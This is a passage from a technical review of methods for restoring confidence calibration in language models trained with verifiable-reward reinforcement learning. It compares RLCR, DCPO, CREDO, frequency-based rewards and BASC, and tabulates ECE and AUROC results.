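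In practice the entropy bonus applies to tokens, and its weight is small (0.001 or 0.002 in the experiments by Jin and colleagues). Across their training runs, higher token entropy was associated with a better chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. The rank correlations were 0.46 to 0.59 on three mathematics tests, but only 0.13 and 0.25 on the two AIME sets. This is modest evidence that entropy helps preserve rare correct answers, but it doesn't show that their frequencies are calibrated.

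Jin and colleagues traced the loss of entropy mainly to tokens in outputs that scored above their group's average. They adjust those tokens' weight in training instead of adding a bonus, which also controls token entropy while keeping accuracy competitive.

### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

Pretraining calibrates base models by minimising log loss, so further supervised training might restore the calibration that RLVR removed. Xie, Liu and Yao tested this in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. For classification tasks, they measured the probability the model gave its chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They trained the model on both kinds of response.

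After this training, the average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and intermediate confidence scores became much more common. Before the training, a program that looked up documents whenever confidence was below a threshold did so for 25% of trivia questions at a threshold of 0.1 and for 31% at 0.9. Afterwards, it did so for 1.6% at 0.1 and 83.5% at 0.9.

These results are for token confidence. Answer frequencies may not improve as much, because for mathematics and trivia Xie and colleagues trained on the model's own correct outputs, which under-represent answers that the model now rarely gives. They chose these outputs because training on GSM8K's written solutions had reduced accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%.

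Suppose answer B is right on 600 of 1,000 questions that the model can't tell apart, C is right on the other 400, and RLVR has raised the frequency of B to 0.988. Sampling one output per question and keeping the correct ones yields about 593 B's and 5 C's. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would answer B 99% of the time. Sampling twenty outputs per question and keeping one correct output where possible would lower this to about 87%, still far above the 60% of questions on which B is right. Training on the answer key's labels would avoid the problem, but it would give the model no reasoning traces to learn from.

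### Rewards for stating the right confidence

Damani and colleagues' main method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a probability p of being right earns the most, on average, when q = p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating an honest confidence.

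Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence has a reward of 0.

RLCR doesn't remove the pressure on answer frequencies. Take the model with a credence of 0.6 in B and 0.4 in C, which answers B in a fraction f of its runs and always states its credence honestly. Its expected reward is

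0.36f + 0.16(1 − f) = 0.16 + 0.2f

The slope is 0.2, the same as under the plain correctness reward, so the model still does best by always answering B, but it now also writes "0.6".

Puri and colleagues' measurements fit this analysis. They measured the share of sampled answers to each question that were distinct. On diagnosis, the share was 0.62 after RLVR and 0.50 after RLCR. On HotpotQA, it was 0.59 after RLVR and 0.62 after RLCR. RLCR, which greatly improved stated confidence in Damani and colleagues' experiments, thus did not consistently make sampled answers more varied.

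Stated confidence can also be incoherent. Damani and colleagues averaged the confidence a model stated for each distinct answer to a question, then added up the averages. These sums should be around 1 for mutually exclusive answers. For a model trained with RLCR, they clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other kinds of question.

Studies disagree on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no reduction, with 62.1% correct on HotpotQA compared with 63.0% for RLVR. Ma and colleagues found a clear drop for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 56.5% on five mathematics tests with RLCR and 60.4% with GRPO. But when they also asked the GRPO model to state its confidence, its average fell to 57.4%, so most of the gap may come from that request. The remaining difference comes from the two small AIME sets, and RLCR did slightly better on the other three tests.

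Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the confidence tokens separately from the reasoning tokens. It sets the target for an output's stated confidence partway between that output's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of its group. If six of eight outputs are right and the outcome and success rate have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for the right outputs and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The success rate is the frequency of the correct answer in the group, so DCPO trains the model to state a confidence based partly on answer frequencies seen during training.

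Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, also used variation between samples as a training target. They sampled several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and used Platt scaling to convert this measure into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating that probability. The training changes only a small adapter that can be switched on after the answer is finished, so it need not affect answer frequencies.

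On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, ECE was 0.03 with this target and 0.33 with a reward based on the Brier score. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.67, so this target produced better-scaled confidence values but was no better at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

### Confidence that survives in the network

Ma and colleagues argue that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations so much that later corrections can't work well. Their evidence is that a classifier reached an average AUROC of only 0.575, but its inputs were token-level statistics, which are a small part of what the network computes.

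Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, tested a GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.775 in mathematics. Instead of sampling one confidence number, they averaged over all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the AUROC to 0.864 without retraining, while ECE stayed near 0.19. After GRPO, the model ranked its answers well but its confidence was on the wrong scale, and sampling a single number hid part of the ranking.

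Models that state their confidence tend to reuse a few numbers, even after training with RLCR or DCPO, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, avoids this by reserving two tokens and defining confidence as the probability of one relative to the other. Training moves that probability directly towards a target like DCPO's. In mathematics, this gave users 372 usable confidence thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR.

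The table compares the five kinds of training. The starting point is the original model for Xie and Jenane, and a model trained only for correctness for the others.

| Training | Type of confidence | Test | ECE without it | ECE with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, after RL (Xie and colleagues) | Token | Seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.034 |
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | Stated | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
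| DCPO (Ma and colleagues) | Stated | Five mathematics tests | 0.372 | 0.128 |
| Entropy target (Jenane and colleagues) | Stated | Trivia and search questions | 0.420 | 0.072 |
| CREDO (Fan and colleagues) | Token, compared with stated | Mathematics, after training on code | 0.335 | 0.117 |

None of these figures is for answer frequency, so a user who samples twenty answers from one of these models and counts how often each one appears has no reason to expect the same improvement.

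### Rewarding the frequencies themselves

A small change to the correctness reward would make calibrated frequencies optimal. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that computes a probability for every option and then samples an answer. The model's reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability it gave that answer. On average, this reward shifts the probabilities in the direction that lowers the Brier score.

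For the model with credences of 0.6 in B and 0.4 in C, the average reward is 0.6 − f for answering B and 0.4 − (1 − f) for answering C, where f is the frequency of B. At f = 0.988, these rewards are −0.39 and 0.39, so training makes C more common. The rewards are equal at f = 0.6, where the frequency matches the credence. In three training runs, *SanSi* had an ECE of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with this reward, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with a supervised loss, at similar accuracy.

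A reasoning model's policy probability is unknown, but the share of the other traces in the group that reach the same answer is an unbiased estimate of it. Subtracting that share from the correctness reward should therefore have the same effect, on average, as subtracting the probability itself. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) uses a related design to train models that imitate survey respondents. If 30% of a group of people chose an option and the model chooses it 50% of the time, outputs that choose it are penalized by 0.2. Because a frequency estimated from a few samples is noisy, the method keeps a running average of it over training.

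Such rewards are better suited to preserving variation than to recovering it. If all 16 traces in a group give the same answer, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no training signal left after subtracting the group average. The other answer would appear in 18% of groups if the main answer's frequency were 0.988, but in only 0.2% if there were one dissent in 7,000 runs. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains models to match a target distribution of outputs, reports that in some runs a category that should have been preserved fell to under 2% of outputs, and that supervised training beforehand did not fully prevent this.

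Calibrated frequencies also make single runs less accurate, for the same reason that people lose money by probability matching. If a model has calibrated credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two answers, always giving the likelier one is right 60% of the time, while giving each in proportion to its credence is right 52% of the time. A majority vote recovers the lost accuracy but requires many runs. Developers whose users see one answer therefore have good reason to prefer a stated confidence, which can match the model's credence without making the answer less accurate.

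### Predicting the frequency from one trace

BASC, a method from Zollo and colleagues, estimates an answer's frequency without a hundred runs or an answer key. For each training question, they sample one output and at least one more, then record whether the final answers match. A single match or mismatch gives little information about one question, but averaging over similar outputs gives a useful estimate. If 70 of 100 outputs with similar internal states match the second sample for the same question, the average frequency of their answers is about 0.7.

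The method first fits a logistic model that predicts a match from the network's internal state at the end of the output. It then uses isotonic regression on separate questions to correct the scale. The procedure needs 800 outputs, two for each of 400 questions. After that, each new question needs only one output. A simpler version skips the first step and corrects the average token probability instead.

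The table gives averages over the 36 pairs of model and dataset in the earlier audit, with ECE also split by type of task.

| Confidence signal | Outputs per new question | ECE | AUROC | ECE, mathematics | ECE, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected token probability | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| Prediction from internal state (five outputs per question in the first step) | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 | 0.045 | 0.123 |
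| Same design, trained on correct answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| Measured frequency | 101 | 0.090 | 0.836 | 0.037 | 0.144 |

The predictors that use no answer key have slightly lower ECE than the frequency they approximate. This is possible because they give similar values to many questions, so overconfidence on some cancels underconfidence on others. However, their lower AUROC shows that they are much worse than the frequency at picking out errors.

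The predictors also reproduce the frequency's mistakes. Zollo and colleagues' guarantee covers only the match between predicted and actual frequency, not any additional gap between frequency and accuracy. Training on correct answers roughly halved the error of the prediction from internal states in question answering, but hardly improved the prediction in mathematics, where frequencies were already well calibrated. In Yang's example of a near-unanimous wrong answer, a perfect predictor of frequency would give that answer a confidence of 0.98.

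Error also increases when the training and test questions come from different datasets. When Zollo and colleagues trained the two-output version on one mathematics dataset and tested it on the other, its ECE was 0.095, compared with 0.046 when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. The corrected token probability had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected token probability. Measured frequency, which needs no fitting, had an ECE of 0.035 on the same tests.
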